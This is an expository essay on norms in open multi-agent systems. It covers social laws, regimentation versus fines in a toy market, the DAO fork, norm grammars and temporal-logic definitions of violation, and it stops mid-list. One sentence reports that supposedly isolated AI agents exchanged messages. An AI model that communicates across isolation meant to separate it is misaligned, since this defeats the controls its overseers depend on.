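# Norms as specifications of behaviour in open multi-agent systems

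## What norms are for when nobody controls all the agents

In a multi-agent system, a norm is an explicit statement of what agents ought or ought not to do, which they can still break. An agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse or trading programs in an electronic market. Computer scientists took up norms in the early 1990s, drawing on law, sociology and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), to specify how a whole system should behave without writing the code for every agent in it.

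### Why one programmer is not enough

A team that writes all the agents itself has little need of norms, since it can program each agent to fit in with the others. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) explained why designers often cannot do this. They had in mind a project at Stanford to populate a planned building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No one person would control the robots, and nobody would want to reprogram all of them whenever one arrived or left.

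One could instead let everybody program freely and deal with clashes as they come up. Two robots on a collision course might appeal to a central traffic controller, or negotiate until each moves a little to its right. Shoham and Tennenholtz had no quarrel with either method, but they thought the number of clashes could become prohibitive, with the controller swamped or the robots negotiating at every step. So they proposed to settle some matters in advance, for instance by a law that every robot keeps to the right of the path. If all robots obey, head-on collisions stop and nobody has to negotiate about them. Each programmer loses the plans that involve driving on the left and gains a dependable assumption about everyone else's robot. (The law must not be too strict, of course: a ban on all motion would prevent collisions too.)

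The basic case for norms is that they give a designer who cannot program the participants some idea of how the system will evolve. They also give participants some idea of how others will behave, which they need in order to plan. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) includes the participants' expectations in its account of a normative system, in which agents act on the belief that others will behave as the norms prescribe.

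That belief is easier to hold about robots in one university department than about strangers in a market. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, call a multi-agent system open when it meets three criteria:

- The internal architecture of the members is not public. An observer has no access to an agent's internal state and can only infer things about it.
- The members do not necessarily share any notion of what is good for the whole. Their goals may conflict, so an agent may fail to conform to the rules, or choose not to.
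- Nobody can predict in advance how the members will behave and interact.

Other writers call a system "open" if agents may enter and leave it at any time. Artikis and Pitt don't include entry and exit in their definition, though an electronic market, one of their main examples, normally allows both.

Under the third criterion, nobody can foresee what the agents will do. A norm still specifies which courses of events are acceptable and, often, what follows an unacceptable one. Participants can't use it to predict each action, but they can plan around it even if they doubt everyone else's honesty. How much a norm helps in practice depends on how many agents comply and what happens to those that don't.

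### A market with one debt

Noriega, Chopra and colleagues observe in *Regulated MAS* that nobody can prevent a buyer from refusing to pay for goods ordered, or a seller from failing to ship goods that the buyer has paid for. The two parties can instead sign a contract, or adopt the rules of the marketplace where they meet, and rely on a third party to help enforce them.

Suppose a small market runs in rounds. The seller delivers the goods at round 0, and the buyer must pay 50 by the end of round 3 or incur a fine of 60. The market's operator wrote neither the buyer's program nor the seller's and cannot inspect either. A run is a possible history of the market, given as a sequence of states and actions. For example, the buyer pays in round 2 in one run, while round 3 ends without any payment in another. Norms like this one, with a condition, a deadline and a sanction, are common in the literature,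 and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defends them as a reasonable compromise between expressiveness and ease of reasoning.

The buyer's duty to pay is an obligation, a requirement to bring something about, usually before a deadline. A prohibition is a requirement not to do something or not to let a state arise. For example, the same market might forbid the seller to sell somebody else's goods. Logically, one of the two notions would be enough, because by the usual equivalence an act is obligatory exactly when its omission is forbidden, that is, not permitted (Logrippo, 2007, *Normative Systems*).

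It is still useful to keep both words, "obligation" and "prohibition", because the two kinds of norm differ in when an agent can break them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) treats obligations as goals to achieve, such as paying a cleaner within the next 30 steps, and prohibitions as conditions to maintain throughout, such as not emptying an orchard of its apples. An agent can therefore break a prohibition at any moment but breaks an obligation only by missing the deadline, so a buyer who has paid nothing in round 1 has not yet done anything wrong.

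On the simplest reading, anything the norms do not forbid is permitted. The buyer may pay in round 1, 2 or 3. Permissions fit less neatly into a specification than obligations and prohibitions, which a designer can write as constraints because they restrict which runs are acceptable. A permission to use some resource adds no such restriction. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, give this as one reason for wanting a general theory of norms instead of constraints that each designer makes up for one domain.

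A violation occurs when an agent fails to meet an obligation or breaks a prohibition. In the market, this happens at the end of round 3 if the buyer has not paid. A sanction is a consequence that the system or the other agents attach to a violation, in this case the fine. Since 60 is more than 50, a buyer that cares only about money is better off paying, provided somebody would notice the violation and could collect the fine.

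Norms can also omit sanctions. Logrippo contrasts the commandment against stealing, which specifies no penalty, with the Code of Hammurabi, which requires a thief to repay thirtyfold for livestock stolen from a god or the court. The commandment is shorter and covers far more cases, but Logrippo suggests that enforcing it depends on further rules like Hammurabi's.

Noriega and colleagues point out that a trading program usually represents a person or a firm. They hold that the rules then apply to the people represented, who bear the consequences. They compare this to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. In general, the owner answers for the filing. On this view, the owner of the buyer's program pays the 60.

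### The ideal and the actual

These definitions all assume that the run without payment can occur. The assumption goes back to a 1993 proposal by Andrew Jones, a philosopher at Oslo, and Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. In the passage that Logrippo quotes, they treat law, computer systems and many other organisations as normative systems, which are sets of interacting agents, human or artificial, whose behaviour one can usefully regard as governed by norms. The norms prescribe how the agents ought to behave, and Artikis and Pitt take from Jones and Sergot the point that the agents need not actually behave that way.

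Jones and Sergot used the library regulations at Imperial College as an illustration. Borrowers ought to return their books on time, but some don't, and the librarian needs rules for late borrowers as much as for punctual ones. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), they argue that we have to take some form of deontic logic seriously as soon as we must make the distinction between "the ideal and the actual" explicit.

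Software specifications had mostly done without that distinction. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained in 1993, in a preface that Boella and colleagues quote, that specifications often just ruled illegal behaviour out, although it is very important to be able to specify what should happen if such behaviour occurs. The difference is easy to state for the market. Let *R* be the set of runs that can happen, and let *C* be the part of *R* in which nobody violates a norm. A specification of the older kind asserts that the actual run lies in *C*. It has nothing to offer about a run in which round 3 ends without payment, so it has no place for the fine either. A norm asserts only that the run ought to lie in *C*, and a sanction describes how things should continue when it does not. (The operator could also take the 50 out of a deposit, so that non-payment becomes impossible and *R* shrinks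 to *C*. This is regimentation, and in such a market the payment rule no longer works as a norm.)

Logrippo doubts that all this vocabulary is necessary. A firewall rule that drops packets from a certain address is a plain instruction of the form "if this event occurs under this condition, do that", and calling it an obligation adds complexity without adding information. Logrippo conjectures that every normative system can take this form. This seems right for firewalls but is less convincing for the market, where the instruction "if 50 has not arrived by the end of round 3, charge 60" could describe either a fine or an optional late-payment tariff. A designer who wants to know how often the market runs as intended has to know which of the two it is, and can tell from the distinction between ideal and actual runs.

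A smaller dispute concerns whether the agents belong inside the normative system. Jones and José Carmo included them in their 2001 definition. Boella and colleagues object that a normative system does not contain the agents, and that this definition leaves out any control the agents may have over the norms. In their own definition, the agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, the agents may change the norms.

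### Prescribed norms and emergent ones

Boella and colleagues use "norm" to mean a principle of right action that binds the members of a group, not the other everyday sense of whatever most people do. They add that such norms do not require a single legislator, since agents may negotiate them or the norms may emerge spontaneously. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied emergence as well as design, because a designer who does not know the agents' make-up beforehand may be unable to work out a good law and may have to let the agents converge on one by trial and error.

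A specification needs written norms. The buyer's owner can read the payment rule before entering the market, and a third party can check a run against it. An outsider must infer an unwritten convention from what agents do, and may then be unable to tell a violation from an unusual habit. Noriega and colleagues similarly exclude from their term "regulation" both a person's private rules, such as not misleading friends, and social conventions, such as greeting everybody when a meeting begins.

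The word "convention" also has a technical meaning. Tennenholtz (1998) uses it for a social law that allows only one joint action, such as everyone keeping to the right of the road, whereas social laws in general may allow several actions and prohibit the rest. A designer can create a convention in this sense. The payment rule is not such a convention, because it lets the buyer choose the round.

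### From social laws to language-model agents

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) brought the work on social laws to the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence with *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*. In their approach, the designer sets the laws before the agents start to act, and they assume that every agent obeys. They knew this was a large assumption. Their 1995 journal article closes with open questions, including how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents. The normative-systems view of 1993 at least included rogue agents in its description.

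Electronic institutions, which appeared around 2000, brought software that could do something about such agents. An electronic institution defines roles, permitted exchanges of messages and norms for agents that its designers did not build. Artikis and Pitt trace the idea to an almost ethnographic study of fish-market auctions, and their example of a norm is close to the one above: the buyer with the winning bid may have to pay before the auctioneer closes the auction. One early version blocked forbidden actions, while a later one applied sanctions such as monetary penalties. Artikis and Pitt compared electronic institutions with social laws, models of business organisations and protocols built on commitments between agents, and found that only the work on electronic institutions had developed mechanisms for dealing with violations. By the time of their survey in 2008, much of the prominent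 work on specifying open systems had left disobedience, the defining worry about such systems, largely untreated for some fifteen years.

By then the researchers had begun to meet under the name "normative multi-agent systems". Boella and colleagues organised a symposium on the subject in April 2005, which attracted social scientists, computer scientists and logicians. A seminar followed in March 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Its organisers, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, reported in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2012) that many researchers were developing their own ad hoc concepts and applications because the field lacked a unified theory. In a chapter that grew out of the same seminar, Noriega and colleagues conceded that there were few actual applications.

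Interest has revived with agents built on large language models. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that builders of these agents may waste effort on problems the older literature has already addressed. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, finds that recent frameworks for enforcing rules on language-model agents are already rebuilding parts of the older theory, but without its results on incentives. The paper is a research agenda and tests no system, so it cannot show how well the older methods work for these agents.

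The problem carries over to agents built on language models, and in one respect it has become harder. Artikis and Pitt assumed that outsiders could not see how an agent worked. Bădică and colleagues describe the knowledge inside a language model as a black box that is hard to inspect, and this is true for the agent's owner as well as the market's operator.

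## How norms differ from limits built into the code

An operator who cannot inspect the buyer's program could use regimentation, which means building the market so that nobody can take the goods without paying. Enforcement leaves the violation possible, but detects and sanctions it. Either method can get the seller its 50, but the resulting markets are rather different.

### Escrow or a fine

Suppose that the goods are a licence key for some software, so that the market's own program can hold them. To regiment payment, the operator sets up an escrow account, which keeps what each party has put in until both have done their part. The trade then runs like this:

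1. The seller puts the key into escrow.
2. The buyer puts in 50, or fails to.
3. Once the balance reaches 50, the program sends the key to the buyer and the money to the seller in a single step.
4. If round 3 ends and the 50 has not arrived, the program returns the key to the seller.

The buyer can ask for the key at any time, but a request without money has no effect. No run contains a state where the buyer has the key and the seller has no money.

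Under enforcement, the seller hands over the key at round 0 and the program checks whether the payment arrives in time. If it does, the obligation ends. Otherwise the program records a violation and charges the fine.

Unlike the first market, the second gives the buyer three rounds of credit, so a buyer that needs the software to earn the 50 can trade under the fine but not under escrow. Escrow removes the credit because an operator can block an action, such as taking the key, but failing to pay is not an action, and nobody can stop round 3 from ending. To regiment an obligation with a deadline, the operator must either turn it into a prohibition (no key before payment) or perform it for the buyer, for example by debiting a deposit. Either way, the buyer needs the money beforehand.

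Enforcement also requires someone to collect the fine of 60. If the buyer keeps an account with the market, the program can debit the fine, so that step is regimented. Otherwise, the duty to pay is another norm that the buyer may break. Noriega and colleagues describe how a further norm may deal with that violation, and another with the next, until someone breaks a norm whose violation no further norm covers. The matter then passes to whatever organisation surrounds the system, such as a court.

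### The comparison with physical law

Noriega and colleagues count a rule as a norm only if agents can break it. They argue that a constraint an agent can't violate looks more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. They see norms as a way to control agents that remain autonomous, so a norm has to leave the agent something to decide. The buyer in the escrow market never decides whether to pay for a key it already has. It only has to learn that keys come after payments, much as a robot learns that it can't drive through walls.

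Other authors count regimentation as one way of implementing a norm. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presents a programming language in which the designer can choose, for each rule, whether to make violations impossible or punish them with a fine. In its train station example, one rule classifies standing on the platform without a ticket as an ordinary violation, and a second rule attaches a fine of 10 to it. A third classifies being on the train without a ticket as viol⊥, a special violation that the language reserves for regimentation.

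Whenever a passenger attempts an action, the system works out which facts would hold afterwards and applies the rules to them. If viol⊥ follows, the system blocks the action. A passenger without a ticket can therefore walk onto the platform and incur the fine, but cannot board. Because every action that would lead to viol⊥ is blocked, a run that starts in a state without viol⊥ never reaches a state that contains it.

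In this language, a designer can replace the gate with a fine by changing viol⊥ to an ordinary violation and adding a sanction. When Dastani and colleagues introduce the station, they describe boarding without a ticket as a more severe violation that brings a higher fine, but their program makes it impossible.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* gives a more abstract version of the same view. Let *M* be a model of everything that can happen in the system, and let Viol(*M*, *n*) be the set of runs that violate the norm *n*. Regimentation makes the runs in this set inaccessible, while sanctioning leaves them accessible and attaches a penalty. The set is the same in both cases, so regimentation and sanctioning seem to be two implementations of a single norm.

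Noriega and colleagues do not keep to their own usage. Later in the chapter they list regimentation and enforcement as two approaches to implementing norms, and they write of "regimented norms". I think the dispute is partly, but not entirely, about wording.

The operator starts with a standard, that nobody should get a key without paying, and then decides how to implement it. People can argue against that standard or repeal it, unlike the conservation of energy. For the buyer, however, it works like a law of physics, because the buyer cannot get a key without paying. A program's spotless record in an escrow market is therefore no evidence that it would pay its debts where it could default.

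Even a regimented agent can usually attempt a prohibited action. Noriega and colleagues describe a model in which an unbreakable prohibition is a lack of institutional power. An agent without the power to perform an official act can attempt it, but the attempt is void. For example, if a bidder announces that the auction is closed, the auction continues.

### What the software can reach

An operator can void an attempted action only if its own system determines the action's effects. Noriega and colleagues therefore distinguish things inside a system, which software represents and can manipulate, from things outside in the world. A bank can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, because the balance is an entry in the bank's own records and its software can refuse any operation that would take the balance below zero. However, the bank cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more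 than the account holds, so it can only have a rule against it.

The licence key was a convenient example because the escrow account can hold it. If the seller trades in oranges, the account can hold the 50 but not the fruit. The program can withhold the money until delivery, but it has to rely on a report of delivery, such as a courier's scan or a message from the buyer. A seller can ship a crate of stones and still get a valid scan, and a buyer can deny that good oranges arrived. Escrow regiments the release of the money once a report comes in. The parties can still break their duties to ship the oranges and report honestly, so the operator still needs somebody to settle disputes.

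What the code can limit depends partly on what the operator is willing to build. An electronic lock on the warehouse would put the oranges at least partly under the code's control. Ghoroghi proposes something similar for buildings, where a program called the verifier would check AI agents' decisions and stop forbidden commands from reaching the heating and cooling equipment.

Noriega and colleagues consider regimentation viable only in totally controlled scenarios, and they doubt that any system fully controls its surroundings. eBay, for example, runs its own auctions but not the computers and networks its users rely on. Technical isolation can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

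### The case for regimentation

Where an operator has the control needed to build a limit into the code, the case for doing so is strong, and strongest in open systems. A fine works only if the operator can find the offender, and a buyer in an open market could take the key, leave before round 3 ends and come back under another name. Noriega and colleagues call the ability to identify a participant a prerequisite for regulating its interactions. Escrow protects the seller without any need to judge the buyer's character. It works even if nobody can identify the buyer, the buyer has no money for a fine, or its program is too crude to take fines into account.

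Some harms are also hard to repair afterwards. Ghoroghi gives an invented example in which the electricity grid's agent asks an office building to cut demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00 on a summer afternoon. The building operator's agent earns more for a bigger cut, so it offers 150 kilowatts and plans to let the rooms warm up. Under a fixed rule, no occupied room may exceed 28 degrees. The verifier predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, give or take one degree, and refuses the command because the temperature could reach 28.5. Within half a minute the agent submits a new plan that cools the building in advance and cuts demand by 120 kilowatts. The worst case is now 27.9 degrees, so the verifier accepts the plan.

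Refusing the command spares the occupants a hot afternoon, whereas a fine would have penalised the harm afterwards. The occupants took no part in the negotiation, and some may tolerate heat badly, so they arguably should not have to rely on deterrence. Ghoroghi would block commands that cause immediate harm to people who cannot renegotiate, provided the verifier can check for that harm in time. Ghoroghi leaves the building's carbon emissions to a later audit, with sanctions for persistent offenders, because one afternoon adds little and the forecasts are less certain.

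By these criteria, the payment rule is a rather poor candidate for regimentation. The seller agreed to the terms, and money can compensate for a financial loss. The main argument for escrow in the market is that it is difficult to collect from strangers, which is less of a problem in a building whose agents act under leases and contracts.

Enforcement also depends on some regimentation. If the buyer could write "50 received" into the operator's ledger, the operator would never detect the violation. Noriega, in a part of the chapter under his own name, calls regimentation unavoidable for some parts of the environment, including the shared vocabulary and the basic interactions. A designer who prefers fines still has to decide which actions to make impossible.

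Neither gates nor enforcement is more efficient in every case. A gate checks everybody, honest or not, and escrow similarly ties up the money of buyers who would have paid anyway. Dastani and colleagues have their station skip individual checks before the platform to prevent queues, and a system of fines can work even if it detects only some violations. But enforcement takes work that a gate avoids, because someone must observe the violation, establish who was responsible, hear any defence and collect the penalty. Which method is more efficient presumably depends on how many agents would misbehave and how many resources each dispute takes.

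### Unforeseen cases and good reasons to disobey

The verifier in Ghoroghi's example cautiously refused the original plan, even though its best estimate was 27.5 degrees and the plan would probably have stayed under the ceiling. The plan would also have broken a lower comfort limit, but the parties could adjust that one by agreement. A check based on a prediction will block some harmless actions if it is strict and allow some harmful ones if it is lax. A faulty sensor makes both errors more likely. Ghoroghi therefore wants agents to be able to appeal to human adjudicators, with compensation for wrongful refusals, which brings back much of the apparatus that regimentation seemed to make unnecessary.

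More serious trouble comes from situations the designer never considered. According to *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, it is often infeasible to anticipate every state that a system and its environment can reach. Noriega mentions an auction whose designers unintentionally exclude human bidders by setting the bidding clock too fast. No bidder can break this limit to show that it is a mistake.

The paper on norm revision has an example in which the rule itself defeats its purpose. Cars on a certain road must stay below 15 km/h or face a fine of €10,000, and the designer also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. The road is 10 km long, so a car at 15 km/h needs 40 minutes. If every car had a device that capped its speed, every car would miss the target until someone changed the devices. Under a fine, a driver can speed and pay. The operator can also cut the fine to €5, which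 the paper suggests as one way to get more cars through in time. (Raising the limit, another of its suggestions, seems cleaner.)

Breaking a good rule can be justified in a particular case. Suppose the licence key turns out to be invalid. Under the fine, the buyer can withhold the 50 and explain why. Noriega suggests that a system might give offenders the benefit of the doubt and let them argue their case, partly because the arguments could help improve the rules. Under escrow, the seller already has the money. The operator could add a round for testing the key before release, but this would not handle other unforeseen problems.

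Dastani and colleagues object that regimentation drastically decreases the autonomy of agents. Losing autonomy hardly seems a harm in itself for a trading program, but its owner can no longer have it buy on credit, for example, or refuse to pay for a dud key. The seller may well welcome these restrictions. The operator also loses some information, because Noriega and colleagues treat non-compliance as a possible sign that the norms need to change, and a regimented market has no violations to learn from. A log of refused requests, which Ghoroghi's verifier would keep, recovers part of this information but cannot show what would have happened if the requests had gone through.

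An operator who alone controls the software can change a gate that blocks an action about as easily as a fine. The fine has the advantage that the operator can adjust it by small amounts. Some participants don't trust the operator, so they prefer code that nobody can change.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that attracted such people in 2016. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, or ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The fund consisted of a smart contract, a program on the ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met. According to the DAO Wiki, the fund's tokens were for use only under the terms of its smart contract code. The wiki listed its balance as about 11.7 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $162 million.

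The code was thus supposed to be the whole agreement. It let members split off from the fund and take their share of the ether, but it paid out before it recorded the payment. In June 2016 somebody exploited this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly. The ledger accepted each withdrawal as valid. If the code is the whole agreement, every possible run is free of violations (*C* equals *R*), so nobody can have done anything wrong.

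Most of those involved disagreed. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, a technical specification of the eventual remedy, calls the ether "stolen". That description requires a rule about whose ether it was, separate from what the program would pay out, and the contract contained no such rule. Friendly hackers who called themselves Robin Hood also set about taking ether to save it, which Fortune (2016) described as stealing the money back. People came to call the contracts that held the ether the "Dark DAO" and the "Whitehat DAO". These names distinguish thieves from rescuers by their intentions, which the code did not address.

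No authority could simply return the money, because every executed transaction on the ledger was irreversible. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that computers running the old software would not accept. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not make the decision alone. An online vote would settle whether the foundation's software adopted the fork by default. The fork would move all the ether in a list of accounts to a new contract, from which holders of DAO tokens could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens.

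The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that an "irregular state change" had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who add new blocks to the ledger, were working on the new version. No ordinary transaction could have had this effect. The fork's supporters had judged a run unacceptable even though the code permitted it, and then changed the system to undo its result.

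Their opponents kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. In a declaration of independence, they conceded that rescuing the investors had felt right at first glance, but objected that it broke Ethereum's promise that applications would run exactly as programmed, without third-party interference. If a majority could reverse one transaction, they argued, every other transaction was open to question, and one person's ether was no longer as good as another's. They also asked who should decide right and wrong in a global community with many laws and beliefs, and called the online vote unrepresentative.

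They adopted "Code is law" as one of their principles. The phrase comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to argue that software regulates what people can do online, much as law does, and that citizens should therefore care who writes it. In the declaration, it became a rule that nobody may reverse transactions for any reason.

The opponents had a strong point about predictability. Anyone who had joined because the ledger was irreversible lost that assurance. But the fork showed that people could rewrite the ledger if enough of them agreed. Its permanence had always depended on developers and miners choosing not to rewrite it, which makes it a norm in Noriega and colleagues' sense. The new principles also allowed changes that fix vulnerabilities in the underlying protocol, so somebody would have to judge which flaws counted as protocol vulnerabilities. Both camps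 were applying standards that The DAO's code did not contain, since the fork's supporters had a view about who owned the ether and its opponents about what the people running a ledger may do to it.

Neither camp could impose its standard on the other. Six days after the fork, Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation would focus its resources on the new chain. He added that it had never opposed other chains built from the same code.

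## What a norm consists of and when it is broken

The DAO had no written norm. Even when a norm is written down, people can tell whether somebody broke it only if it specifies who must do what, and by when.

### The parts of a norm

The payment rule in the market has six parts: an addressee (the agent that has to act), a type (obligation or prohibition), a trigger, content, a deadline and a sanction. The operator of an open market doesn't know in advance who will trade there, so the rule applies to the role of buyer, which covers any agent that takes a delivery.

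Social scientists who study human institutions use a similar list. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom proposed a syntax for rules, norms and shared strategies. Its name, ADICO, stands for attributes (whom a statement applies to), deontic (must, may or must not), aim (the action or outcome), conditions (when and where) and "or else" (what follows non-compliance).

Computer scientists often write a norm as a tuple, which is an ordered list. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* uses the form (cond; Z(φ); d; san), where Z is O for an obligation or F for a prohibition, and φ is what the norm requires or forbids. The payment rule becomes (delivered; O(paid); end of round 3; fine of 60).

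| Part | In the market | ADICO | Tuple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | the buyer | attributes | no separate place |
| Type | obligation | deontic | Z |
| Trigger | the seller delivers | conditions | cond |
| Content | 50 reaches the seller | aim | φ |
| Deadline | end of round 3 | conditions | d |
| Sanction | fine of 60 | or else | san |

The tuple has no place for the addressee, so an agent can be fined for another agent's failure. In one example from the paper on norm revision, two cars stand at opposite ends of a narrow road. Car 1 must move and car 2 must wait, or car 2 pays €10,000. The content of this norm is "car 1 moves and car 2 waits", so if car 1 stalls, the norm is broken and car 2 owes the fine even though it waited. Two norms with one addressee each would avoid this.

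An ADICO statement always has an addressee, because one with no stated attributes applies by default to all members of the group. Ghorbani, Aldewereld and colleagues translated the grammar into a logic for software agents in *Shared Strategies in Artificial Agent Societies*, and they warn that its vocabulary differs from that of agent research. In ADICO, a statement with all five components is a "rule", so the payment norm counts as a rule. The word "norm" covers only statements without an "or else", such as the expectation that people shake hands when introduced. A person who refuses may damage a relationship but faces no fixed penalty. A statement that also lacks the deontic is a "shared strategy". Their example is that the Dutch have dinner around 5:30. Nobody has to do this, but restaurants can plan for it.

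The "or else" is usually a statement with components of its own. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, analyse a rule that requires the owners of wastewater treatment plants to submit an operations plan within a year, or else the responsible department will suspend the plant's licence. The main statement is addressed to the owners, but the "or else" is addressed to the department. The market's operator has a similar choice, since the fine could be a duty of the buyer to pay 60 or a duty of the operator to charge it. These are different norms that different agents can break. The consequence also need not be a fine. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that locking a person up is forbidden but becomes permitted if that person commits a crime.

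In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno), a norm can also list beneficiaries, rewards for compliance, and exceptions, which are situations where nobody may punish the addressee. In the market, an exception could excuse a buyer that received a dud key. Naming the seller as beneficiary would show who may complain about a missing payment.

### The life of one instance

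The operator writes the payment norm once, but each delivery creates a separate debt. If a buyer takes deliveries in rounds 0, 1 and 2, it has three debts with three deadlines, and a single payment of 50 should settle only one of them. Distinguishing the norm from its instances is therefore useful. López y López and colleagues use "norm instance" for the copy that each addressee adopts and reasons about. For checking a run, it is more convenient to treat an instance as a record of one addressee's duty after one triggering event.

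An instance of the payment norm begins when the seller delivers. It is then in force, which means that the buyer has a duty but has not yet violated anything. It can end in three ways:

- The buyer pays in time and fulfils it.
- The deadline passes without payment, and the buyer has violated it.
- Somebody with the authority to do so cancels it. For example, the seller may waive the debt, or the operator may repeal the norm for trades already under way.

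Prohibitions work slightly differently, because the addressee can fulfil one only by complying until the end of the period it covers. Cancelled instances of a norm belong in a separate category, since the buyer neither kept to the norm nor broke it. An operator who counted waived debts as payments would overestimate how reliable its buyers are.

In *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues present a language in which a designer can program when norms begin and end. The program stores the current obligations, permissions and prohibitions as facts, and each rule adds or deletes facts when its conditions hold. In their auction example, a rule can add the winner's obligation to pay once there is a single valid bid. They point out that deontic logics disagree about whether fulfilling an obligation ends it, and their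 language lets the designer decide whether to delete the obligation after payment.

They also observe that nobody can sanction the violation of an obligation to act if the obligation has no deadline. A buyer with unlimited time can always intend to pay tomorrow. The framework of López y López and colleagues has no separate place for a deadline, and it activates a punishing norm when the goals of the original norm are "unsatisfied". In the market, those goals are already unsatisfied in round 1, when the buyer still has two more rounds to pay. A designer could fix this by adding "round 3 has ended" to the conditions of the punishing norm, but would have to remember to add such a condition every time.

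ADICO puts deadlines under the conditions, which makes it easy to mistake a deadline for a trigger. The revised grammar that Siddiki and colleagues describe splits the conditions into activation conditions, which determine when a statement applies, and execution constraints, which qualify how or when the addressee must act. They class "within one year" in the wastewater rule as an activation condition, but "within 20 business days" in a related rule as an execution constraint. If the year is an activation condition, the duty to submit a plan applies only during that year, so an owner who has submitted nothing by the end no longer has to submit one. If the year is an execution constraint, that owner is late in submitting the plan.

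### Violation on a run

Whether the buyer has broken the norm depends on the order of events, so a formal definition of violation has to refer to time. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) surveys the logics used for this. The simplest is linear temporal logic, in which a formula can be true at one point of a run and false at another. The definition needs the operator "until", usually written U. *A* U *B* is true at some point of a run if *B* holds then or later, and *A* holds at every point from then up to, but not necessarily including, the first at which *B* holds. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and".

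Let a run be the sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, where *s*ᵢ is the state at the end of round *i*. Suppose that the norm's condition becomes true at *s*ᵢ and that *s*ₖ is the first state from then on in which the deadline *d* holds. The definitions of violation for the three kinds of norm are then as follows:

- **Achieving φ by the deadline.** The agent violates the obligation at *s*ₖ if φ is false in every state from *s*ᵢ to *s*ₖ. In symbols, ¬φ U (*d* ∧ ¬φ) is true at *s*ᵢ.
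- **Maintaining φ until the deadline.** The agent violates the obligation at the first state from *s*ᵢ to *s*ₖ in which φ is false. In symbols, ¬*d* U ¬φ is true at *s*ᵢ.
- **Avoiding φ until the deadline.** The agent violates the prohibition at the first state from *s*ᵢ to *s*ₖ in which φ is true. In symbols, ¬*d* U φ is true at *s*ᵢ.

A run violates the norm if, at some point, the condition holds and the relevant formula is true. García-Camino and colleagues noticed the problem that nobody can violate an obligation to achieve something if its deadline never arrives. In that case, prohibitions and obligations to maintain something can still be violated, but they last forever.

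Maintaining φ is the same as avoiding ¬φ. A seller who must keep the goods insured until delivery must not let the insurance lapse before then. A specification could therefore use prohibitions instead of obligations to maintain, and there is some case for this, because the letter O alone does not show which kind of obligation the designer means. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* writes the rule that cars must stay below 50 km/h on a certain road as (inRoad; O(speedbelow50); outOfRoad; €5). According to the paper, a norm in force persists only until somebody obeys it, violates it or reaches the deadline. Read literally, this means that a car entering the road at 40 km/h has obeyed at once and may then accelerate to 90. The rule is clearly meant to keep the car below 50 throughout, which F(speed50orabove) would have expressed unambiguously.

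Under the definitions above, a norm that never expires needs a deadline formula that is never true. The same paper instead uses ⊤, which is always true, and stipulates that this means "always". By the definitions, that deadline arrives immediately, so the norm would cover only the state that triggered it. The norm also still applies in the state where the deadline arrives, so a car that has just left the road at 60 km/h would violate the speed rule. A designer who doesn't want this can replace ¬*d* U φ with ¬*d* U (¬*d* ∧ φ).

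Actions that take several rounds create another ambiguity. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that plans the response to an earthquake and must not build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks. Their definition of a prohibition could mean either that the agent must not start the action within that period or that the agent must not both start and finish it then. On the second reading the agent cannot break this norm, because a shelter takes 4 time units to build and would be unfinished when the prohibition ended even if the agent started immediately after the shocks. The same ambiguity arises if the buyer's bank transfer leaves in round 3 and arrives in round 4.

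### Payment in round 2 and payment in round 5

The market norm's condition is "delivered", which holds only at *s*₀, and its deadline holds at *s*₃. Let "paid" become true when 50 reaches the seller and stay true afterwards. Payment is an obligation to achieve something, so a run violates it if ¬paid U (deadline ∧ ¬paid) is true at *s*₀.

Suppose the buyer pays in round 2. Then "paid" is false at *s*₀ and *s*₁ but true at *s*₂. There is no unbroken series of unpaid states up to the deadline, so the formula is false. The instance was in force for two rounds, and the buyer fulfilled it in round 2.

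If the buyer pays in round 5, "paid" is false at *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, so the formula is true and the violation occurs at *s*₃. Nothing that happens later can change this, because the formula depends only on the first four states. But the definition leaves open whether the buyer still had to pay the 50 in rounds 4 and 5. There are at least three possible answers:

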